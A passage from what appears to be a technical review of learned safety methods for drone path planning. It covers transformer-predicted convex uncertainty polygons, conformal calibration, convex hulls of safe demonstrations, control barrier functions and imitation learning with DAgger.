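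A linear layer then turns each position into a list of 864 numbers, and the confidence level becomes one more list of the same length. All 101 lists pass through the six layers of a transformer encoder, a type of network common in language processing. Each layer updates every list with a weighted mixture of all the others, and training sets the weights. By the last layer, the list that began as the confidence level contains information about all 100 positions. A small final network converts this list alone into eight numbers, the coordinates of the four corners, and the software then reverses the scaling.

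This design suits the task because the positions have no meaningful order, and attention, the mixing step, doesn't need one. Attention also relates every position directly to every other, even those at opposite ends of the sample. The network does the same number of calculations for every sample of a given size, whereas the time an integer search takes depends on the problem.

Xiang and Chen state that the design guarantees convex regions, but four unconstrained corners need not form a convex polygon. Suppose the network returns (0, 0), (10, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 10). The third corner is inside the triangle formed by the other three, so joining the corners in order gives a dart with a notch. A planner that checks one inequality per side would then make the dangerous mistake of treating the point (6, 1) as free, because that point is inside the dart but fails the inequality for the side from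 (3, 3) to (0, 10).

Taking the convex hull of the four corners solves this problem. The hull may be a triangle, but taking it can only add area, so it never reduces coverage. The problem was probably rare in the experiments because all the training polygons were convex, but the software should always take the hull.

### Training with several correct answers

Because the expert's polygon changes from run to run, Xiang and Chen prepared 100 expert polygons for each combination of three distributions and five confidence levels. This took about 24 hours, or just under a minute per polygon.

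In each training step, the network receives a sample of positions and returns its corners v. The training program picks ten of the 100 expert polygons at random, v₁ to v₁₀, and measures the distance to the nearest:

loss = min over m = 1, …, 10 of d(v, vₘ).

It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss.

Comparing the output with a single random expert polygon would give worse results, because the network would learn an average of the answers. For example, a square centred on a circular Gaussian distribution can hold 90% of it, and so can the same square turned by 45 degrees. Averaging each corner of the first with the neighbouring corner of the second gives a square turned by 22.5 degrees, which has 15% less area and holds only 86% of the distribution. Comparing the output only with the nearest expert polygon lets the network learn one correct polygon without having to match the others.

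The expert polygons are fitted to the whole distribution rather than to the 100 positions in each input, so preparing inputs is quick for simple distributions. Xiang and Chen generated 320,000 samples in two minutes for one distribution and 40 minutes for another, but the most complex distribution took about 30 hours.

### Coverage in 15,000 tests

The three distributions were a two-dimensional binomial, a fan-shaped distribution like the one in the previous section, and the output of a trajectory predictor based on Gaussian mixture regression. Each input from the predictor had 300 positions instead of 100. Xiang and Chen ran 1,000 tests for each distribution at each of five confidence levels. They counted a polygon as correct if it contained at least the required share of 100,000 positions from the same distribution.

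The table gives the percentage of correct polygons and how much larger their average area was than that of a polygon the paper lists as optimal.

| Level | Binomial: correct | Extra area | Fan: correct | Extra area | Predictor: correct | Extra area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.7% | 7% | 98.7% | 21% | 93.1% | 28% |
| 85% | 99.8% | 21% | 99.8% | 12% | 95.2% | 44% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 20% | 99.7% | 6% | 99.8% | 47% |
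| 95% | 98.9% | 17% | 100% | 29% | 95.6% | 44% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 34% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 43% |

Of the 15,000 polygons, 212 held less than the required share, and 163 of those were for the trajectory predictor. Most fell only slightly short. The worst was a polygon for the binomial distribution at the 99% level, which covered only 97.66%. The aircraft would be outside it 2.34% of the time, more than twice the permitted 1%.

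Xiang and Chen report the coverage errors as mean squared errors, but the values match root mean squared errors. For the fan at the 99% level, every polygon's coverage was between 99.96% and 99.99%, so every error was between 0.96 and 0.99 percentage points. The reported value is 0.98%, whereas the mean of the squared errors would be about 0.01%. Read this way, the values are below 1 percentage point for the binomial and the fan but reach 1.79 for the predictor, although they state that all are below 1.

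The network was far more reliable than the expert on the same inputs. With 100 positions from the fan, the expert's polygons were correct in between 52% and 75% of tests, depending on the level. For the binomial at the 80% level, more data made the expert worse, and its success rate fell from 31% with 100 positions to 15% with 2,000. Larger samples reduce random variation, but the expert still tends to fit its polygon too tightly, so more results end up just below the target. The training polygons must have been better than the expert's usual output, because a network that copied that output would also have fallen short. Xiang and Chen either selected the polygons or used more data to make them.

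### Area at equal coverage

At the same confidence level, the network's polygons were 2% to 40% smaller than bounding boxes fitted to the same positions. This comparison favours the network, because the boxes covered more than the requested share. Setting the boxes to a lower level makes the comparison fairer. When Xiang and Chen set them to 80%, their average coverage works out at about 91% for all three distributions, close to the network's at the 90% level.

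| Distribution | Network at 90%: coverage | Area | Box at 80%: coverage | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 89.5–91.0% | 51.4 | 87.6–99.4% | 45.7 |
| Fan | 89.4–90.9% | 2,229 | 80.3–99.8% | 2,343 |
| Predictor | 88.3–91.8% | 0.00441 | 84.0–96.4% | 0.00364 |

At the same average coverage, the box is 11% smaller than the network's polygon for the binomial, 17% smaller for the predictor and 5% larger for the fan. The network's main advantage is that its coverage hardly varies. Boxes sometimes cover 80% and sometimes nearly everything, and an engineer using them would not know which.

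The box results also show that at least one of the listed optimal areas is too large. For the binomial at the 95% level, the listed optimum has an area of 55.0, but boxes fitted to 2,000 positions at the 85% setting had an average area of only 50.1, and all of them covered at least 95.65%. A box is a four-sided polygon, so the listed optimum can't be the smallest one. This is probably again because the solver counts grid points instead of measuring area. The network's polygon for this level has an area of 64.5, which is at least 29% more than necessary, rather than the 17% given in the first table.

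### Speed

Xiang and Chen report that the network is about ten times as fast as the other methods. If the search takes 0.8 seconds per region, the network would cut the time for twenty regions from 16 seconds to 1.6, and a graphics processor could calculate all twenty at once in even less time.

The comparison measures the time each method needs to produce one correct polygon. If failed attempts count, a method that succeeds in 10.8% of cases, as the expert did for the predictor at the 80% level, needs more than nine attempts on average. The repeated attempts alone could account for most of a tenfold difference. That part of the difference would matter little to a drone, which can't tell which polygons are correct and can't repeat the search until one is. The tests also ran on a desktop computer with a large graphics card, and few small drones can carry that much computing power.

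A comparison with a fast search would be more informative. In an earlier test, Wu and Chen's box method fitted a region in 0.02 seconds without any training, and its coverage was close to the requested level.

### How much the network learns from its input

In 1,000 tests on the fan, the network's coverage stayed between 89.4% and 90.9%, while the expert's ranged from 75.6% to 98.4% on the same samples. The network's narrow range is surprising because the network receives only 100 positions. If a region holds exactly 90% of a distribution, the number of positions inside it, out of 100, typically varies by three from one sample to the next. A sample of this size can't distinguish a region that holds 89% from one that holds 91%.

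Most of the network's accuracy must therefore come from its training. In those 320,000 samples it received up to 32 million positions, along with polygons that fit their distribution, and it only had to reproduce one of these polygons. The test samples were new, but they represented the same situation, with positions drawn from the same distribution.

If the distributions are fixed and known, an even simpler option is to store the polygons in a table. The experiments involve three distributions and five levels, so the table would need only fifteen polygons. Looking one up takes almost no time, and the polygon doesn't change with the sample. A network becomes useful when the distribution varies too much for a table, for instance with the wind, the type of aircraft and the time since take-off. Testing a network for that use would require leaving entire distributions out of the training data.

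The results would probably be less precise. With an unfamiliar distribution, the network would have to estimate the region's size from the 100 positions, which leaves an uncertainty of two or three percentage points in coverage. For its polygons to reach 90% coverage in 95% of cases, they would have to cover about 94% or 95% on average, which would make them larger.

Training on many distributions would also take longer. With 10,000 distributions, five levels and ten polygons for each combination, the expert would have to produce 500,000 polygons. Each takes just under a minute, so one computer would need about 11 months. An engineer could divide the work among many computers or train with fewer polygons per combination.

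The experiments also barely vary the confidence level, another of the network's inputs. Training and testing both used levels of 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%. In the earlier examples, sharing a 10% risk among six regions for a drone and five other aircraft required a level of 98.3% for each region, which is between two training values. Sharing a 5% risk among twenty time steps required 99.75% for each step, which is above all the training values. The results don't show how well the network handles either level.

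Xiang and Chen have continued this work. Chen's *Publications* lists a 2026 article they wrote together on learning convex obstacle spaces for path planning, and a book chapter on safe path planning under uncertainty.

### Enlarging the polygons by a calibrated factor

Conformal prediction can correct the polygons without retraining the network. The engineer collects situations that were not in the network's training data. A situation is one distribution of positions, such as departures of one aircraft type in a given wind. For each situation, the network draws a polygon from its 100 positions, and the engineer measures how much the polygon would have to grow to contain another position from the same situation.

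With the polygon's centre at (x̄, ȳ), each side k can again have the form aₖ(x − x̄) + bₖ(y − ȳ) ≤ 1. The required factor for a position (x, y) is then

s = max over k of [aₖ(x − x̄) + bₖ(y − ȳ)].

If s is below 1, the position is inside. For a square that extends 50 metres from its centre in each direction, a position 60 metres to the right of the centre and 20 metres above it has a score of 1.2, so the square would have to grow by 20% to reach it.

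With 199 situations and one new position in each, the conformal rule for 90% coverage selects the 180th smallest score. If that score is 1.15, the software enlarges every future polygon by 15% about its centre, which adds 32% to its area. The next aircraft, in a new situation from the same source, is then inside its polygon with a probability of at least 90%. As with any conformal set, this holds even if the network is poor, but the polygons must then be enlarged more.

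That guarantee is an average over situations, so some polygons may hold far less than 90%. A stricter version limits how often this happens. The engineer generates many positions in each situation and records the factor at which the polygon holds 90% of them. Using the 190th smallest of the 199 factors gives a 95% probability that the next situation's polygon holds at least 90% of that situation's distribution. This probability corresponds to the percentage of correct polygons in the experiments, but applies to new situations rather than familiar ones.

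The published results show how such a correction would change the size of the polygons on the familiar distributions. For the predictor at the 80% level, 931 of 1,000 polygons were correct. To guarantee 95%, the rule selects the 951st of the 1,000 factors, which is above 1, so the polygons would grow. For the binomial at the 99% level, 987 polygons were correct, so the 951st factor is at most 1 and the polygons could shrink. Most of these polygons cover about 99.9%, which explains why they are so large.

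Correcting the worst polygon would require a larger scaling factor. In the simple case of a disc around a circular Gaussian, raising the coverage from 97.66% to 99% requires scaling the radius by 1.11, which increases the area by 23%.

### Calibration needs many situations

The experiments include 15,000 tests but only three distributions. Treating each distribution as one situation gives three scores. For a 90% guarantee, the rule uses the fourth smallest score, which does not exist when there are only three, so no finite factor is enough. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine situations, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. Running 1,000 more tests on the fan would make the calibration more precise for the fan, but would not guarantee anything for a route with a different shape.

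Calibration takes much less computing time than training because it doesn't need the expert. At the speed Xiang and Chen report for their trajectory predictor, generating 100,000 positions in each of 199 situations would take about six hours.

A single factor for all situations can work badly if the network fails completely in a few of them. Suppose its polygon is usually accurate, but in some situations it returns a polygon from its training that is 300 metres from the right place. A polygon that extends 50 metres from its centre would need a factor of about six to reach the aircraft. If the network fails this way in 12% of situations, a 90% guarantee has to cover some of them, so every polygon becomes about six times as wide and takes up about 36 times the area. If it fails in 8%, the factor can stay close to 1 and the guarantee still holds, but a drone in one of those situations has almost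 no protection.

A simple count of the 100 input positions can detect such failures during flight. If a polygon holds 90% of the distribution, about 90 of the positions should be inside it. The software can reject the polygon if 20 or more are outside and use a slower method instead. This rule rejects a polygon that holds 90% about once in 500 times, and it rejects nearly every polygon that holds only 60%. A polygon that holds 80% passes almost half the time, so the check can't replace calibration. The engineer should calibrate the complete system, including the check and the slower method, because both affect which regions the drone uses.

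A flight past another aircraft also needs protection at every time step. The engineer can give each situation a single score, the largest among its twenty polygons, as in the method of Huang and colleagues. One factor then covers the whole encounter, and the required number of situations stays the same.

### A similar network with a conformal margin

*Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Zhang, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) adds a conformal margin to a transformer that imitates a different calculation. This expert calculation moves zonotopes through a linear system whose equations are unknown. It uses a set of linear models that includes every model consistent with the recorded data, provided that the noise stays within known limits, and moves the zonotope through all of them at once. The result is guaranteed to contain every reachable state,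 but in the paper's test, each step after the first few takes about 0.4 seconds.

To save time, Zhang and colleagues use longer steps for this calculation and then fill in the moments between with either the exact method, which keeps the guarantee, or the transformer. The transformer takes the current zonotope and the next one from the long-step calculation, with the centre and each line segment as a separate item, and returns the zonotope for the next short step. In a test with five state variables and six short steps, the full calculation took 1.9 seconds, exact filling-in took 0.84 and the transformer version took 0.22. Most of the 0.22 seconds went into the long steps, which the transformer doesn't replace.

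The network made the sets too narrow to keep the guarantee. On average, its uncorrected sets were 77% as wide as those of the full calculation, compared with 84% for exact filling-in. Zhang and colleagues then calibrated at the 95% level. They scored each calibration case by the furthest that any simulated state lay outside the predicted set in any coordinate, which gave a margin of 0.013 in every direction. Unlike the factor for the polygons, this margin can't be negative, so the correction never shrinks a set.

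The corrected sets were 80% as wide as the guaranteed sets from the full calculation. They may still contain every reachable state, because the guaranteed sets were about four times as wide as sets computed from the true equations. But the margin covers a new state with 95% probability, provided that state comes from the same source as the calibration data, and a rare sequence of disturbances can still take the aircraft outside the set. Zhang and colleagues recommend the exact version when an engineer needs containment in every case.

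Zhang and colleagues calibrated the network on inputs from the full calculation so that the data would match those in training. In use, however, the network receives sets from the long-step calculation and its own earlier outputs, which the calibration data may not resemble. They rely on their experiment to show that the margin still holds in use, but they report the widths of the sets and the running times rather than measured coverage.

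The polygon network has the same weakness if an engineer calibrates it on perfect simulated positions but the drone later supplies positions from a noisy sensor or a different predictor. The calibration inputs should come from the equipment and software that the drone will use. Even then, the simulated aircraft may behave differently from real ones. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh describe this as a typical problem in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, because the distribution of simulated trajectories usually differs from the real one.

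An engineer can use recorded departures instead of the simulator, but they supply much less data. Each departure gives only one position at a given moment, so they can support the average guarantee but not the stricter one, which needs many positions per situation. The 199 cases should also be independent, so if each has its own 100 input positions and one new position to check, the engineer needs about 20,000 departures. For a single runway in one set of conditions, 100 departures are enough to draw the polygon and 199 more are enough to calibrate it, but the resulting factor is valid only for those conditions.

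## Convex safe sets inferred from safe demonstrations

The polygon network describes where another aircraft may be, but a drone also needs a safe set of its own. Recorded flights can help find one, because any state a drone passed through before landing without trouble was safe at least once. A planner restricted to the recorded states can do little more than repeat old flights, so engineers want to fill the gaps between those states. Taking their convex hull is the easiest way, but it is valid only under certain conditions.

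### Averaging two safe flights

Suppose the dynamics are linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with no disturbances, and that the permitted states and the permitted inputs each form a convex set. Take two safe flights, one with states x(k) and inputs u(k), the other with states y(k) and inputs v(k). Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 and average the flights at every time step:

z(k) = λx(k) + (1 − λ)y(k),

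w(k) = λu(k) + (1 − λ)v(k).

An aircraft in state z(k) that applies the input w(k) moves to

Az(k) + Bw(k) = λ[Ax(k) + Bu(k)] + (1 − λ)[Ay(k) + Bv(k)] = λx(k+1) + (1 − λ)y(k+1),

which is z(k+1). The averaged inputs therefore produce the averaged states. Each z(k) is on the segment between two permitted states, so it is permitted too, and the same holds for the inputs. The averaged flight is safe.

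The argument extends to any number of flights, and any recorded state can be treated as the start of its flight. If all the flights end in a state where the aircraft can remain, such as a hover, every state in the convex hull of the recorded states is safe.

The descending drone in the section on proofs has linear dynamics. Suppose one drone starts 12 metres above the minimum altitude, descending at 6 metres per second, and another starts 2 metres above it, descending at 2 metres per second. With full braking, both level off exactly at the minimum altitude. The average of these two descents starts at 7 metres, descending at 4 metres per second. Its descent rate falls by 2, 1 and 1 metres per second in successive seconds, taking it through heights of 3 metres and 1 metre. It also levels off at the minimum altitude, so we know it is safe without flying it.

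Now suppose a hill with a radius of 200 metres stands in the middle of a route. Half the pilots pass 300 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 300 metres to the right. Every flight is safe, but averaging the two paths equally gives a path through the centre of the hill. Any weight between 1/6 and 5/6 on either path also gives a path that hits it. The proof fails even if the dynamics are linear, because airspace with a hill in it is not convex.

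Behaviour cloning can make the same mistake, because a network trained on both groups' commands tends to learn their average.

Separating the left-hand flights from the right-hand ones does not always keep the hill out of the convex hull. If a pilot leaves the route, flies around the hill and returns, the hull of that single path contains the straight line between where the pilot left and rejoined the route, which passes through the hill.

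A minimum altitude causes no such problem, because all permitted states are on one side of a flat boundary. Another aircraft does cause it, because a drone can pass on either side. The minimum speed of a fixed-wing aircraft can also cause it. The average of two velocities of 50 metres per second, one 60 degrees left of north and the other 60 degrees right, is only 25 metres per second due north, which may be below the stall speed.

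### Planning back to earlier flights

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) uses the convex hull for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state. Model predictive control plans only N steps ahead, so a plan can stay within every limit and still end outside the safe set.

Their controller therefore has a terminal condition: the last planned state must be in the convex hull of all states from earlier successful runs. At every step, the controller minimises

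c(x₀, u₀) + … + c(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + P(x_N),

where c is the cost of one step and P estimates the cost of finishing the task from x_N. To calculate P, the controller writes x_N as a weighted average of recorded states and takes the same average of the costs that the earlier runs still had ahead of them. If several sets of weights are possible, it uses the cheapest.

The averaging proof guarantees that the controller never runs out of valid plans. After applying the first input of a plan, the controller can keep the other N − 1 and add one more. The plan's final state x_N is a weighted average of recorded states, so the controller averages the inputs that earlier runs applied at those states, using the same weights. The new final state is the same weighted average of the states that came next in those runs, so it is also in the hull. A similar argument shows that the total cost never rises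 from one run to the next.

The guarantee requires an exact linear model without disturbances, convex limits and costs, and one successful run to start from. In the paper's example, an object moves along a line with limits on its position, speed and acceleration. With four-step plans, the cost fell from 57.20 in the initial run to 49.93 in the next, just above the optimum of 49.92. With two-step plans, the controller needed 44 runs and ended 0.13% above the optimum.

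*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) presents an earlier version that also works for nonlinear dynamics and nonconvex limits. It requires a plan to end at a recorded state instead of anywhere in the hull. The recorded inputs then give a known way to finish, so no averaging is needed. Near the hill, a plan could end on a left-hand flight or a right-hand one, but not between them. However, choosing among individual states is an integer problem. On the linear example, this version took two hours to converge, compared with 40 seconds for the convex one.

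### When the wind differs from the recording

A recorded flight reflects the disturbances of that day. A convex hull of states from calm flights includes the drone's state at 12 metres, but in the downdraught from the earlier example the same descent needs 15 metres. On a windy day, a controller that treated every state in the hull as safe could take the drone below the minimum altitude.

Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, address this by using reachable sets instead of single states. For each state the system visits, they consider every state it could pass through on its way back to the previous safe set, under any disturbance within known limits. The convex hull of these reachable sets is safe under all such disturbances. The safe set begins as a small region around the target and grows from run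 to run. The recordings determine only where it grows, since the safety guarantee comes from the model and the disturbance limits.

Later methods relax other assumptions. *RLO-MPC* (2021) doesn't require the controller to measure the full state, and takes the convex hull of the states of a disturbance-free model. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) allows for model errors by building the hull from predicted tubes instead of measured trajectories. Rosolia and colleagues report that, in hardware tests, a related controller drove a one-tenth-scale race car at the limit of its handling. That controller used linear models fitted to local data, so the proof for a single known linear system does not cover it.

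### Averaging behaviour instead of states

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take the convex hull of policies rather than states. They describe each moment of a flight by a list of features, numbers between 0 and 1 that might record whether the drone is over a village or too close to another aircraft. A policy π then has feature expectations

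F(π) = E[Σ γᵏ f(x(k), u(k))], summed over all time steps k,

where f is the list of features and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Each safety limit has the form φ·F(π) ≤ ξ, with weights φ and a threshold ξ that the learner does not know. The demonstrators can have different, unknown goals and need not be good at achieving them, but every one of their policies must satisfy all the limits.

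Suppose the policies π₁ and π₂ do so. Before each flight, a drone chooses π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. Its expected cost is

λ φ·F(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ·F(π₂) ≤ ξ,

so the random choice also satisfies the limit. This proof does not need linear dynamics or convex airspace, because it averages over whole flights. At the hill, some flights pass on the left and the others on the right, and none hits it.

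The hull also admits any other policy with the same feature expectations, so the method can only infer limits on quantities that an engineer has included as features. Suppose the only feature is sideways position, which before scaling averages −300 metres for pilots who pass the hill on the left and 300 metres for those who pass on the right. The learner would accept a policy that flies straight at the hill, because its average of 0 lies between the two. Adding a feature for time spent inside the hill prevents this, because that time is zero for both groups, and therefore everywhere in the hull, but positive for the straight flight.

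Lindner and colleagues prove that, with the right features, the hull is the largest set that can be inferred to be safe from the demonstrations. Any policy outside the hull violates some possible limits that all the demonstrators satisfy.

They also prove that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, cannot guarantee safety. Suppose noise rules allow at most half of all flights over each of two villages, and every route crosses one of them. The expert must choose between the routes at random with equal probability. A reward that explains this must value both routes equally. Flying over the same village every time then earns the same reward but breaks the rule.

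### A limit on the average flight

The inequality above limits the expected cost, not the outcome of each flight. Suppose the limit is an average of one second per flight inside another aircraft's separation zone, ignoring the discount. A policy satisfies this limit if the aircraft spends one second in the zone on every flight, or if it stays clear on 99 flights out of 100 and spends 100 seconds in the zone on the other.

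The discount weakens the limit further. If γ is 0.99 per second, a violation after five minutes counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

The exception is a cost that is exactly zero for every demonstrated policy. Every policy in the hull then has an expected cost of zero, and since costs cannot be negative, the probability of a violation on any flight is zero. But recordings cannot establish that a cost is exactly zero, because even a hold-out test with no collisions gives only an upper limit on the collision rate.

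### Hulls built from uncertain estimates

The learner must estimate each policy's feature expectations from a limited number of flights. If an estimate is too high, the hull can include unsafe points. A guaranteed hull avoids this by including only the points that are in the hull for every possible combination of true values.

Suppose there is a single feature, and the estimates for two policies are 2 and 6, each with an error of up to 0.5. The ordinary hull runs from 2 to 6. The true values could be as close as 2.5 and 5.5, so the guaranteed hull covers only that range. If the possible error is more than 2, the guaranteed hull is empty. The guaranteed hull also becomes slow to compute with many features, and Lindner and colleagues use the ordinary hull in their implementation.

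For the ordinary hull, they give a formula for the number of flights that keeps any violation below a chosen size. The proof leaves out a square, so the formula can give too small a number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a rough idea of how many flights are needed. With γ = 0.99 and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, a policy's total cost is between 0 and 100. To be 95% confident that none of 200 policies has its cost underestimated by more than 1, an engineer needs about 41,000 flights from each. Fewer are needed if costs vary little between flights, but one or two demonstrations of a manoeuvre provide almost no guarantee of this kind.

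### Tests on grids and at a road junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the learner may visit ten of the cells. Over 100 random repetitions, the method consistently returned safe policies and approached the best safe result as it received more demonstrations. None of the inverse reinforcement learning variants learned safe policies.

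The researchers also compared the convex method with an idealised form of imitation that stores the demonstrators' exact policies and chooses the best one for each new goal. The two did equally well until the dynamics changed. The demonstrators had moved at random 20% of the time, and when the researchers removed this randomness, the stored policies became unsafe. The convex method remained safe because its limits apply to outcomes and it computes a new policy for the new dynamics. A safe set of states transfers less easily, as in the example of the heavier drone and the wall.

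The second test used a simulated car at a four-way junction. From demonstrations of left and right turns, the method learned limits that also kept the car safe when it had to drive straight on. The car remained safe when the other drivers changed from defensive to aggressive. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but violated speed limits and minimum distances that conflicted with its goal.

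The convex method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When it could not find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction, and these cases count as safe in the results. A multirotor drone could often hover instead, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot. The demonstrations were synthetic, and the driving results come from only five random repetitions.

### Learning from what experts avoid

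The methods described so far use demonstrations only as evidence of what is safe. If the expert also behaves optimally, the options the expert passes up are evidence of what is forbidden.

Suppose a pilot flies between two waypoints 1,000 metres apart and makes a detour that reaches 300 metres to the left halfway along. The route is about 1,166 metres long. If the pilot always takes the shortest permitted route, every shorter route must contain a forbidden point, including those that detour less than 300 metres to the right, where nobody has flown. The learner can't tell where on each route that point is.

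Lindner and colleagues derive a similar rule for policies. Suppose pilots who want to fly low average 150 metres above the ground, and pilots who want to fly high average 600. If both groups fly as low or as high as the limits allow, a policy that averages 140 metres must break a limit, because otherwise the low-flying pilots would have used it. With several features, some policies can't be classified as safe or unsafe from the demonstrations.

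To draw such conclusions, the learner must know something about the expert's goals or assume that the expert pursues them well. Lindner and colleagues note that a method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) allows some uncertainty about the goals but requires fully known dynamics. If a pilot makes the detour out of habit, the learner would treat safe airspace as unsafe, which is inefficient but seldom dangerous. The more serious risk is a hazard that no demonstration reveals. A second hill five kilometres away does not affect the pilot's route, so a planner that treats all remaining airspace as safe could fly the aircraft into that hill.

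### Staying close to the demonstrations

A learner can avoid treating dangerous gaps between demonstrations as safe by staying near states the expert has visited. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) estimates the region the demonstrations occupy. When the robot nears the edge of this region, it makes small trial movements to find a way back, or stops.

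On a surgical robot that followed a line on a moving platform, this raised the share of completed runs from 24% to 52% and reduced collisions from 76% to 12%. The robot halted in the remaining 36% of runs. The method assumes that the system comes to rest after every step, so it does not suit a fast-moving aircraft, which may be unable to stop before it leaves the region.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, take the aircraft's motion into account. They start with known dynamics and known forbidden states, and use demonstrations to find a control barrier function b(x). This function resembles the value function V, but need not give the best achievable margin. Its safe set contains the states with b(x) ≥ 0. In every state of a surrounding region, some permitted input u must satisfy

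∇b · f(x, u) + κb(x) ≥ 0,

where f is the rate of change of the state and κ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which b changes. Well inside the safe set, b may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge, so the aircraft never has to cross it.

The learner looks for a function that satisfies three conditions at sampled states:

- At demonstrated states, except those near the edge of the region, b is at least a positive margin.
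- In a thin layer around the demonstrated region, b is at most a negative margin.
- At every demonstrated state, the expert's own input satisfies the inequality above with a margin m to spare.

A proof also has to cover the states between the samples. Suppose the inequality holds with margin m at the samples, every state in the region is within a distance ε of a sample, and the left side of the inequality changes by at most L per unit of distance. The left side can then fall by at most Lε between samples, so the inequality holds throughout the region if ε ≤ m/L. The other two conditions lead to similar requirements. The demonstrations must therefore be dense and the function smooth. It also helps if the experts steer away from danger, as in the recoveries recorded with SAFE-GIL, because this increases m.

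Robey and colleagues checked these conditions on a system with two state variables. With ε about 0.017 and m = 0.01, L could be at most 0.6. They used the slope at each sample for L, but a strict proof needs a bound on the slope everywhere within ε of the sample. The search for b was a convex problem, but the learned safe set was a ring, which is not convex. The method can therefore exclude a hill in the middle of a safe region.

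The required density is harder to achieve with more variables. The demonstrated region was about 56 times as wide as ε, so covering a square of that width takes roughly 3,000 samples. Covering the same width in six variables would take about 30 billion. When b is a neural network, how fast its gradient changes is also difficult to bound, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general method except sampling.

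*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof to imperfect models and sensors whose errors the engineer can bound. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. For an aircraft camera, the error bound would have to hold in glare and rain, the same difficulty as in the taxiing study.

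There is little evidence from aircraft for any of the methods in this section. The most direct test is a simulation by Robey and colleagues in which two aircraft swap sides in a horizontal plane without coming too close. The demonstrations came from an algorithm that started from 400 random states, and from people playing a web-based game. The two aircraft have six state variables in total, and the controller steers both. A drone near a runway would control only its own flight, so its barrier function would have to satisfy the inequality for every manoeuvre the departing aircraft might make.

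## Simulation and hardware tests of controllers that imitate an expert

Demonstrations can also train the flight controller itself, most simply by behaviour cloning. It is hard to keep the aircraft safe in states that the expert never visited. Researchers have tried adding such states to the training data or filtering the network's commands during operation. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and robot arms, with a few real quadrotor flights.

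### How small errors grow

Suppose a pilot always keeps a drone within 5 metres of the planned track, and a network trained on these flights makes a small steering error. The drone drifts to 8 metres, where there is no training data, so the network has to extrapolate. Its next command is probably worse, and the drone drifts further, which is called compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Suppose a flight has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the network departs from the expert's command in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. The expected total cost J then satisfies

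J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π is the network and π* is the expert.

A drone that receives five commands per second for 20 seconds has T = 100. If ε is 0.1% and each mistake affected only one step, the expected extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1. The bound is 10, a hundred times as much, because it covers the case in which one mistake takes the drone into unfamiliar states and every later step fails too. In that case, the expected number of failed steps is 4.9, and it nearly quadruples to 18.8 if the flight lasts 40 seconds.

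The bound assumes that the network usually gives exactly the expert's command. This is realistic when the network chooses among a few buttons, but a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous commands the error can grow exponentially with T, even if the system settles by itself after a disturbance. For example, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

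The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic network that imitates the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise at least one of the systems. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the trained networks.

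Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert stabilises the system and the recorded flights are spread widely enough around the usual path. Networks that output several commands at once, called an action chunk, also did better in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

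### Recording the network's own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects demonstrations in the states that the network itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the network control the system, and record the states it reaches.
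3. Ask the expert for the right command in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, and apart from a constant, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the aircraft reaches under the network's control, and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert always recovers within five steps, u is at most 5, and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. If a single wrong command can make a collision unavoidable, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears. DAgger therefore helps most when the aircraft is well inside the safe set, where the expert can still correct a mistake.

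Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game with a human expert. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off.

Step 2 is dangerous on a real aircraft because a partly trained network has to fly it. Step 3 is also awkward for a pilot, who has to name the right command for a situation without flying the aircraft. Both problems are smaller in a simulator with an algorithm as the expert.

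### Aerobatic manoeuvres from few pilot flights

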